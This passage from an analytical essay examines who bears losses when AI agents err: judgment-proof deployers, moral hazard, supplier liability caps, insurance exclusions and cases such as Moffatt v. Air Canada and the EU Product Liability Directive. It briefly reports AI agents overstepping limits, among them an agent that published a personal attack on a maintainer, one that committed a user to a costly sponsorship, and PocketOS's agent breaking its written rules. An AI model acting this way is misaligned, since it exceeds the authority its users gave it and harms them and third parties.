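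A negligence rule reduces this problem somewhat, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. For a firm with $300,000, the precaution then removes all $3,000 of expected liability rather than $2,400. That is still less than the $5,000 cost, so neither rule gets this firm to buy it. Under negligence, though, the purchase pays for any firm with at least $500,000. Shavell finds the same general advantage for negligence in a model where care takes effort rather than money. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that strict liability produces more care when care costs money. Negligence does better in this example even though the precaution costs money, so the ranking seems to depend on details of the model.

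Such a firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance. Without the precaution, full cover would cost the firm $20,000 a year at a fair price (1% × $2 million), and 85% of that would compensate customers for harm from leaked records beyond what the firm could have paid itself.

A government could make insurance compulsory or require every deployer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement may exclude parties who should be allowed to participate. If every firm that gave an agent access to customer records needed $2 million in assets, a firm with $300,000 couldn't use such an agent, even if it could easily pay for both a $5,000 precaution and the remaining harm, which would average $4,000 a year.

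Another solution is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the risk. Shavell's 1986 article mentions employers' liability for what their employees do. For an agent, the obvious candidate is the developer, which can build in the precaution and usually has more than $300,000. But "developer" includes the application seller, which may be tiny. A five-person start-up with 10,000 customers could cause far more harm than it could pay for, so it has the same weak incentive to take care as the small firm.

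Individuals can be judgment-proof too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and hadn't reviewed the post. If the operator of such an agent is a hobbyist with no savings, the threat of damages gives them little reason to be careful, and the maintainer may never collect. Yao would leave the developer open to primary liability if its system let the agent publish harmful claims without review.

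### Spreading the loss and keeping people careful

A developer can also act as an insurer. If 100,000 small firms each have a 0.2% chance per year of losing $500,000, about 200 of them will lose it in a typical year, for a total of $100 million. The developer could cover those losses by charging every firm an extra $1,000 a year. This *risk spreading* replaces each firm's small chance of ruin with a predictable fee.

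This works only if the failures are mostly independent, as fires at different bakeries are. Everyone who uses the same agent runs the same software, so a faulty update could make it fail at one firm in 20 in the same week. Those 5,000 firms would lose a total of $2.5 billion, but the developer would have collected only $100 million.

Calabresi counted uncompensated losses among the costs of accidents. Posner objects that compensation only moves money from one person to another, and that the true cost is the extra charge for running the insurance. He also questions whether moving money from rich to poor raises total well-being, since a rich person may value an extra dollar more. This is a fair objection to forcing the rich to pay, but it has less force when a small firm buys its own protection, because an owner who willingly pays to avoid a risk is better off regardless of how much other people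 value money.

The more serious problem with spreading losses is *moral hazard*: people tend to take less care when somebody else will pay. Suppose the small firm's owner can phone every supplier whose bank details change. The calls take $300 worth of time a year and halve the remaining chance of failure, from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents $500 of expected loss. The owner will make the calls if the firm bears the loss, but has no financial reason to if it expects a full refund.

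A partial refund doesn't easily solve this. The calls are financially worth making only if the owner bears at least 60% of the loss (300 ÷ 500), or $300,000, which could close the firm. The owner could afford an excess of a few thousand dollars, as in ordinary insurance, but that would be far too small to justify the calls.

If somebody can check how much care a party takes, it is better to reward that care directly. In Shavell's 1986 model, insured parties take the right amount of care when insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't observe precautions and full insurance is compulsory, insured parties take no care at all. Shavell expects insurers to be better at verifying safety devices than at monitoring behavior.

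Agents may be easier to insure than people in one respect, because the software can log every action. A log can show whether a confirmation screen was switched on, who approved a new payee and how long they took, but not whether they phoned the supplier first or just clicked.

There is some evidence that liability affects behaviour in practice. Posner cites studies in which liability for negligence reduced accidents, including car accidents. Calabresi thought that workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault, had greatly reduced accidents at work. Posner replies that it isn't clear whether the scheme made any consistent difference, and that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. None of this research concerns people who use software. Even full reimbursement wouldn't compensate a bakery's owner for a lost weekend or an angry customer, so the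 owner would still have some reason to be careful.

### The case against making developers pay for everything

If the developer is the least-cost avoider for small customers and can also spread their losses, there is a case for making it pay for all of them. Its customers would then cover those losses through the price, but some would get less value in return than others.

Suppose a developer has a million users: 900,000 individuals, 99,900 small firms and 100 enterprises, all with the 0.2% chance of failure. Refunding every loss would cost an average of $113.5 million a year. If the developer charged everyone the same price, each user would pay an extra $113.50 a year, for protection worth $4 to an individual and $100,000 to an enterprise. Individuals would therefore pay part of the cost of protecting enterprises, which is known as a *cross-subsidy*.

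The developer can reduce the subsidy by charging businesses more than individuals, but careful firms would still subsidise careless ones. Suppose that half the small firms have a 0.1% chance of a failure that costs $500,000, and half have a 0.5% chance. Their expected losses are $500 and $2,500, and a developer that can't tell them apart adds $1,500 to everyone's price. A careful firm that would gain $1,200 a year from the agent, before counting losses, would use it if it paid only for its own $500 expected loss, but not if it had to pay $1,500. As careful firms leave, the average loss rises, and so does the price for the rest.

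George Priest, an American law professor, similarly argued in the 1980s that courts forced every buyer to purchase insurance along with a product when they made manufacturers pay for more injuries. In his account, low-risk buyers paid for high-risk ones and dropped out, poorer buyers paid for the larger lost earnings of richer ones, and some manufacturers withdrew their products. An agent developer with unlimited liability might likewise refuse to sell bakeries an agent that can access their bank accounts, but still sell it to companies large enough to sign a contract limiting what the developer owes.

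Part of the price rise replaces a cost the small firm already bears. If the firm bears its own losses, its agent's failures cost it an average of $1,000 a year, though the cost comes as a rare disaster rather than a bill. Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under strict liability, the price correctly reflects the risk even if customers don't know how large it is. A firm that would gain only $800 from the agent should stop using it, and a price that includes the $1,000 would lead it to do so. Little is lost if a product disappears for this reason. The objection to the price rise is strongest when the price rises by more than the customer's own risk, as it does for the careful firm that pays $1,500 to cover a $500 risk.

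The developer can also try to distinguish between customers by risk. It could charge less to firms that leave confirmations on, cap the size of payments on the cheapest plan, and charge more for access to a bank account than to a calendar. An insurer would do the same, but the developer has better data. These measures add administrative costs, however. If investigating a $2,000 claim takes $300 of staff time, protecting individuals costs 15% more.

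A more modest rule would make the developer pay only for failures that it should have prevented. The developer would owe the small firm a refund if it had left out the $502 precaution, but not for the 0.2% of cases in which the agent fails even with the precaution. This would reduce the cross-subsidy and still give users a reason to be careful, but they would bear the rare $500,000 loss, which a small firm can't afford. I don't see a version of the rule that avoids both problems, and a small firm may need insurance for the remaining risk.

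Posner criticized Calabresi for concluding that the existing system should be replaced because it was imperfect, without showing that any real alternative would work better. The same criticism applies to developers who predict that liability would drive them out of the market for small customers, and to critics who predict that it would make agents safe. Both need evidence about how liability affects prices, precautions and sales, and so far there is very little of it for agents.

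### Splitting the loss between user and developer

Yao proposes dividing responsibility for agents' mistakes according to who controlled the harmful step. In one of the paper's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't afford that and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

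The agent chose how to pursue the goal Heyneman had given it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods the client doesn't control and usually isn't liable for. The developer, or another company that set up the agent, could therefore be liable if the agent was able to make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

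The paper is about legal doctrine rather than economics, but its result is close to Calabresi's. A developer can build a spending cap at little cost, while no user can easily watch an agent that negotiates at night. Yao wants agents to request confirmation before any high-risk action, defined as one that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences. Companies that control an agent's logs would also have to preserve them, and a court could hold missing logs against the company. This gives the duty to keep logs to whoever can do it most cheaply, and makes it easier to check whether users took care.

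Users could switch some confirmations off. In Yao's scheme, a waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk may increase the user's share of the loss, but it wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent later defames a stranger. This suits the enterprise in the example, which can turn off a confirmation screen that causes $100,000 of friction, spend $20,000 on its own control and accept responsibility for the result.

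The small firm could sign the same waiver by clicking "don't ask again". It would save $500 a year in friction but lose protection worth $4,000 a year. An owner who has never seen the $4,000 figure has hardly made an informed choice, and only the developer can estimate that figure.

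## What contracts and insurance do with the loss today

Suppliers mostly write their contracts so that the deployer bears the loss when an agent goes wrong. Enterprises can sometimes negotiate better terms, but small firms usually can't, so they must bear the loss or insure against it. Insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related losses from the policies that small firms commonly hold.

### What a supplier promises

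Under the agent section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 2026), users decide what access and authority to give an agent and are "responsible for actions [agents] take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts. If the agent makes a wrong payment, the terms direct the user to the bank or payment provider.

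Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, reports that suppliers typically provide software "as is", meaning they don't promise it will be accurate, reliable or suitable for the job. If an agent approves the wrong supplier payment, the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Clifford Chance sees a contradiction here, because the supplier largely controls whether the agent stays within the permissions the customer has set.

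OpenAI provides its service to individuals "as is" under its *Terms of Use* (2026). Business customers get slightly more protection, because OpenAI promises in the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation describes an agent that asks before paying a new supplier, and the agent pays without asking, the bakery may have a claim.

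### A $500,000 loss under a $2,400 cap

A *liability cap* is a contract term that limits how much a supplier must pay. OpenAI's business agreement sets the cap at the amount the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from May 2026, still describes a twelve-month cap.

Suppose the small firm from the previous section pays $200 a month for its agent and loses $500,000. It can recover at most $2,400 (12 × $200), or 0.48% of the loss. If the agent fails in the second month, the firm may have paid only $400, which is then the cap.

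The table applies the same arithmetic to the previous section's three deployers, with invented fees.

| | Individual | Small firm | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $20 a month | $200 a month | $1 million a year |
| Loss | $2,000 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Most the deployer can recover | $240 | $2,400 | $1 million |
| Share of the loss | 12% | 0.48% | 2% |

The small firm does worst here, although different fees could change the ranking. OpenAI caps its liability to consumers at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so someone on a free personal plan could recover up to $100.

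The customer may recover even less than these amounts, because it must first show that OpenAI is liable, and both sets of terms exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, with some exceptions for businesses. Clifford Chance points out that agents are likely to cause the losses that technology contracts tend to exclude, including lost revenue, lost customers and deleted data. This exclusion hardly matters to the small firm, because the cap would limit its recovery anyway. It matters more to an enterprise that has negotiated a $20 million cap, if most of its loss is lost profit.

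OpenAI's liability cap for business customers doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. To prove either, a customer would need evidence of how the agent failed, but Clifford Chance warns that customers may have no contractual right to see logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation. OpenAI also sends most disputes to private arbitration. Individuals can opt out within 30 days or use a small claims court, which is probably the only sensible option for a $240 claim.

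There is a reasonable case for capping the supplier's liability. If the small firm's agent has a 0.2% chance of failing each year, covering the whole loss would cost the supplier an average of $1,000 a year, or 42% of the $2,400 it charges. Many customers would prefer a lower price with a cap. Clifford Chance acknowledges that buyers often have to trade off a product's price against a fair division of liability.

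But a cap this low gives the supplier little reason to prevent failures. The previous section's precaution saved the small firm an average of $4,000 a year, but it would save a supplier that owes at most $2,400 an average of only $19.20 (0.8% × $2,400). The supplier would spend $2 on the precaution, but it would spend $50 only if customers were willing to pay more for a safer agent.

### Claims by third parties

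An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's costs, here the costs of a third party's claim. OpenAI's indemnities to its customers concern intellectual property. If an agent copies a photographer's picture into a company's brochure and the photographer sues the company, OpenAI may have to pay.

OpenAI makes this promise about its models' output to customers who build on its models and to customers on the plans it calls "Enterprise". Those plans don't include ChatGPT Business, which a small firm is more likely to buy. Eligible customers can lose the protection if they switched off or ignored relevant safety features, or if they should have known that the output was infringing. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta or preview features.

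None of this would help the bakery if its agent cancelled a customer's wedding cake or emailed a supplier's bank details to strangers. Clifford Chance says that standard indemnities typically don't cover what an agent does or fails to do, so the business using the agent has no clear way to pass on the cost of such claims.

Customers also indemnify suppliers. The business agreement requires them to cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to their content, applications they have built, or their breach of the agreement. If the accounting company built the bakery's agent on an OpenAI model and the flour supplier sued OpenAI over something the agent did, the accounting company might have to pay OpenAI's costs. The accounting company will probably also have capped what it owes the bakery. The bakery has no contract with OpenAI in this case, so it couldn't bring a contractual claim against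 OpenAI, even for the $2,400.

A bakery that runs its agent on the owner's personal subscription takes on a broader obligation. OpenAI's consumer terms require any business or organisation that uses the service to cover third-party claims "arising out of or relating to" that use. The $100 minimum and the twelve-month cap limit OpenAI's liability but not the bakery's. Verizon found that many employees use personal AI accounts for work. Few of them have authority to accept such a term for their employer.

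Even a shop without an agent can be bound by terms like these. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which govern the product listings that shops supply to OpenAI, limit OpenAI's total liability to $1,000.

### Who can get better terms

Clifford Chance advises companies with high-value or custom-built agents to ask for higher liability caps, wider indemnities and access to logs. Companies are more likely to get these terms if they pay substantial sums or are already large customers of the supplier. Customers who buy an off-the-shelf product may not be able to negotiate. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better terms over time, as they did when online software subscriptions were new.

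Some countries protect consumers who can't negotiate their contracts. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance against them. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Both laws define a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or business, so they don't protect the bakery's owner when an agent pays the flour invoice. It is less clear whether they protect a freelance illustrator whose agent handles both client invoices and household bills.

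Since November 2023, Australia's rules on unfair terms have covered standard contracts with small businesses, defined as those with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover below A$10 million. A wholesaler with 12 staff and A$30 million in revenue therefore qualifies. A cap on the supplier's liability isn't automatically unfair, because the supplier can argue that it reasonably needs the cap to protect its legitimate interests. A supplier that charges $200 a month has a decent argument that it can't cover every customer's losses.

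Small firms' protection varies by country. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows courts to disregard some unreasonable exclusions of liability in standard contracts between businesses, and German courts can also review such contracts for unfairness. In the United States, a firm generally has to show that a term is unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce, and judges rarely accept this argument from a business. An American bakery is therefore mostly bound by the terms its owner clicked through, except where the law doesn't let a supplier exclude liability.

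### Why insurers exclude AI

The bakery could instead pay an insurer to take the risk. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often agents will fail and how much each failure will cost.

Suppose 10,000 small firms want cover for a $500,000 loss, and the insurer thinks each firm's yearly chance of that loss is either 0.2% or 1% but can't tell which. If it assumes 0.6%, it charges each firm $3,000 and collects $30 million. It pays out about $10 million if the true chance is 0.2%, but about $50 million if it is 1%. Adding customers doesn't reduce this danger, because the same error affects every policy. The insurer could charge everyone $5,000 to cover the 1% case, or it could refuse to cover the risk.

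*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a similar explanation. Insurers have little history of AI losses, and AI can repeat a single error thousands of times. If a faulty AI camera system on a production line approves an entire defective batch, the manufacturer may face thousands of claims at once.

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses without pricing them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". About twenty years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies covered hacking and data breaches in the same way. They excluded those losses and began selling separate cyber policies.

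### Exclusions in general liability policies

A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property, or harms them in certain other ways, such as by defaming them. Most American insurers base these policies on forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO made available three optional exclusions for harms arising out of generative AI. The broadest applies to all the types of harm described above. Another applies only to "personal and advertising injury", the category that includes defamation, and the third applies only to injury and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work.

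Suppose a customer emails the bakery to ask whether a cake contains nuts, and the agent wrongly says it doesn't. The customer has an allergic reaction and sues. If the bakery's policy had the broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay, and the bakery might have too little money to compensate the customer. The exclusion could apply even if AI did only a small part of the work. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, explains that a builder who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim if that estimate contributed to it.

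General liability insurance covers harm to other people, so even without the exclusion, it wouldn't pay for the bakery's own loss if the agent paid the flour invoice twice.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", which seems broad enough to include agents built on language models. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes filings in which some insurers explicitly name autonomous agents in their definitions, and predicts litigation over the scope of those definitions.

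It is unclear how many firms have these exclusions in their policies. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state insurance filings up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. Nearly all of the 4,078 records (3,955) concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly hold. But an insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records without having added the exclusion to anybody's policy.

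The title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than this evidence, since the article relies on the same 2,369 records. The article does show that big insurers are interested. By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). He defended exclusions, saying that without them insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler she expected insurers to adopt the forms quickly, though competition might hold some back because a policy with a sweeping AI exclusion is harder to sell.

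Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI in September. That could help a deployer because the insurer has no AI exclusion to cite, but the two sides may still dispute the claim. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could also cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

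Other kinds of policy may still pay. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* argues that a chatbot that leaks personal information has caused an ordinary privacy incident, and that wrong advice from a model may be an ordinary professional-liability loss. Chubb was also among the insurers that filed AI exclusions, but those were for general liability. A bakery's owner would have to read several policies to find out which, if any, covers the agent.

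### Insurance for agents

A few insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, announced a policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. It will be available from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

The policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output, or when an outsider manipulates it. Cover may include the cost of investigating the incident, money the firm can't recover after a wrong payment, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It may also include legal costs and damages when a third party sues.

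*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes some of the claims Cowbell has in mind. In one, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays some invoices twice, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue the bookkeeper for the resulting penalties and interest.

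These are close to the losses a bakery would worry about, much closer than anything in a general liability policy. But some of the triggers assume the deployer has set rules that the agent could break. If the owner gave the agent full access to the bank account and never required approval, a wrong payment wouldn't exceed the agent's scope or bypass an approval, so the owner would have to rely on a broader trigger, such as inaccurate output.

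Neither account of the launch gives a price, a maximum payout or a list of exclusions, so nobody can yet judge how much protection the policy offers. Cowbell will sell it through wholesale brokers on a "non-admitted" basis. Non-admitted insurers have more freedom over prices and wording, but if one fails, a state guaranty fund generally won't pay its customers' claims.

Cowbell also sells a cyber policy, Prime One, to organisations with $250 million to $1 billion in revenue. It also covers AI-related incidents and has limits of up to $10 million. Another insurer, HSB, offered AI cover to smaller firms before Cowbell did. It launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026, according to Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors*, an anonymous web guide.

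Individuals have fewer options. Some home insurers sell cyber cover as an add-on, but it usually covers losses from crimes such as online fraud and identity theft, not mistakes such as an agent booking the wrong flight. Cowbell's Prime One policy can cover theft of an employee's personal funds after a cyber event, so someone who works for a large company might have protection that a self-employed person lacks.

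### Whether insurance solves the small firm's problem

In principle, insurance suits a small firm well. In Bernoulli's logarithmic model, an owner with total wealth of $600,000 would pay up to about $2,150 a year to insure against a 0.2% annual chance of losing $500,000. An insurer could charge $2,000, twice the average annual loss, to cover its staff, brokers and profit as well as claims, and the owner would still be better off.

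An uncertain insurer might charge $5,000, and at that price the same owner would rather keep the risk. Owners who know their agents are riskier would still buy, so the price would rise as careful firms left, just as it did when the developer covered every loss. Economists call this *adverse selection*.

Insurers can reduce the problem by checking each applicant. Cowbell will assess how well a firm monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern them. This also rewards firms for taking care, which limits moral hazard. But checking is relatively expensive for small customers. A $500 review would equal half of the small firm's $1,000 average loss, but only 0.5% of the $100,000 average loss of an enterprise with $50 million at stake. Software might make reviews cheaper. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading.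 Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026), plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

Many small firms don't buy even the insurance that already exists. According to DSIT, 47% of all UK businesses have cyber cover. If larger firms are at least as likely as micro businesses to buy it, between 35% and 47% of micro businesses have it. In the United States, 60% of small-business owners lack cover for advertising liability, according to *Small business AI ad use surges, but coverage and compliance lag behind* (Rosanes, 2026). Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

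The suppliers' contracts also make insurance more expensive. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's rights against whoever caused the loss, but those rights are no better than the customer's were. If it pays the small firm $500,000, it can recover at most $2,400 from the agent's supplier. The insurer has to charge its customers for the rest, so small firms pay for the agent's failures through their premiums, and the supplier still has little reason to prevent those failures.

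Insurance can also pay too late to keep a firm open, as it did for Knights of Old. Or it can pay too little, because most policies have an excess (also called a deductible). An excess of $5,000 would use up most of the median American small firm's $6,000 in cash before the insurer paid anything.

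## Who is liable in law when an agent causes harm

A supplier's liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. A customer who falls ill because the bakery's agent gave wrong advice about nuts never agreed to the cap, and can sue whoever the law holds responsible. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, so the customer can't sue the agent and has to find a person or company to sue, much as the victim of an animal attack sues its owner. The obvious choice is the deployer, because that is who the customer dealt with.

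### Why the deployer usually answers first

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the ticket, applied six days later, and spent months asking for a partial refund.

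In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

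Moffatt still had to establish *negligent misrepresentation*. This required showing that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in giving it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt another $20.)

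Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling against Air Canada as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is also a modest precedent, because small-claims decisions don't bind higher courts and Air Canada offered almost no evidence. The airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might have won.

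The reasoning in the Air Canada case doesn't depend on the company's size, so a bakery would be responsible for its website too. Reasonable care is harder to define for a bakery. An airline can test a chatbot on thousands of questions before launch, while the bakery's owner may only be able to try a few. If courts expect the same testing from both, the owner will struggle to meet the standard.

Some claims hardly depend on how careful the deployer was. If a bakery's agent cancels a couple's wedding cake order, the couple generally doesn't have to prove that the bakery was careless. The bakery promised a cake and didn't deliver it, which is a breach of contract whether an agent, an employee or the owner made the mistake.

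### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives 1 January 2026 as the date the law took effect.

The victim still has to prove a case before anybody is liable, and the defendant can dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. If the bakery's agent pays a customer's refund to a stranger, the bakery can't blame the agent, but it can argue that the application seller should have built in a confirmation step. The application seller can't blame the agent's autonomy either, whether the customer or the bakery brings the claim.

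AB 316 probably changed the law less than it might seem to. The law firm Baker Botts thinks it makes explicit what courts were likely to conclude anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* notes that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill. It has no exemption for small firms or individuals.

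### The Federal Trade Commission

A regulator can also act against a deployer or developer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

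Agents don't always follow their instructions. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules, although it never exceeded its access. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed, because somebody gave it that access. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan summarizes the position as extending consumer protection liability to what autonomous agents do.

Ferguson seems less willing to hold a developer responsible for what its customers do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought a provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its own AI could do. The FTC set the Rytr order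 aside in December 2025.

In April 2026, FTC Chair Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but shouldn't become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). A bakery whose agent misleads customers therefore has more reason to worry about FTC enforcement than a laboratory that only supplied the model. Ferguson's remarks are one official's views, not a rule or a court decision.

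### Claims against the developer in the United States

A victim may prefer to sue the developer, which often has more money than the deployer. According to an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the victim could argue that the agent was defectively designed or lacked adequate safeguards, or that the developer failed to warn users about its limits. Florida's attorney general has made this kind of argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

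A developer may also be liable because of its role in the deployer's business. Job applicants sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff, alleging that its AI screening tool discriminated against them. The court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as an agent, in the legal sense, of the employers that used its tool. If that theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could recover directly from the vendor, even though the employer chose to use the tool.

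Developers can also face claims from companies whose systems their agents enter. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked this because Amazon hadn't authorised the access and the customers' permission wasn't enough. The dispute had reached a federal appeals court by June. If the ruling stands, a deployer can't assume that letting an agent use its account makes the agent's access lawful.

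These routes help the bakery's customers more than they help the bakery. American courts generally don't let a buyer sue for negligence or product liability when a product's failure to work properly causes only financial loss. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the bakery can usually claim only under its contract with the agent's vendor, up to the vendor's liability cap.

### Colorado and the SAFE AI Act

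When both the deployer and the developer are at fault, a court has to divide the loss between them. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law that includes a rule for this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that courts will divide responsibility according to each party's relative fault.

Suppose a small firm in Denver uses an agent to shortlist job applicants, and the agent unlawfully discriminates against one of them. A court awards the applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault for a biased model and the firm 30% at fault for ignoring complaints. If each pays only its share, the firm owes $30,000. This rule covers only claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, and only where a covered system materially influenced an important decision. It wouldn't apply to a misdirected invoice or a deleted database.

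The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposal was a discussion draft in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If "third parties" has its usual meaning, the proposal would help the rental firms that PocketOS's agent left without bookings, but not PocketOS.

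### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Victims have broader grounds to sue the developer in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Products placed on the market before that date stay under the 1985 directive.

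A claimant must first show that a *product* was involved. The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and it treats the company that develops an AI system as the manufacturer. It excludes free, open-source software unless it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist's free, open-source agent may therefore fall outside the directive, but the paid model it runs on may still be covered.

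The victim then has to show a defect. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts can consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning after release, and its cybersecurity. An agent that can delete a person's files without asking might well fail this test, but courts will have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from software known to make mistakes.

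Proving a defect in a language model could be very difficult, so the directive also has rules about evidence. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a case is so technically complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

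The last step is to show a kind of *damage* that the directive covers, and this requirement puts small firms at a disadvantage. Only natural persons (human beings, rather than companies) can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes even in part.

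| Loss caused by a defective agent | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| A customer's allergic reaction | Yes, if the customer claims |
| An individual's family photographs | Yes, unless a backup restores them for free |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for work and at home | Yes |
| A freelancer's files, used for work and at home | No |
| A company's accounts | No |
| Money sent to the wrong account | Probably not, whoever loses it |

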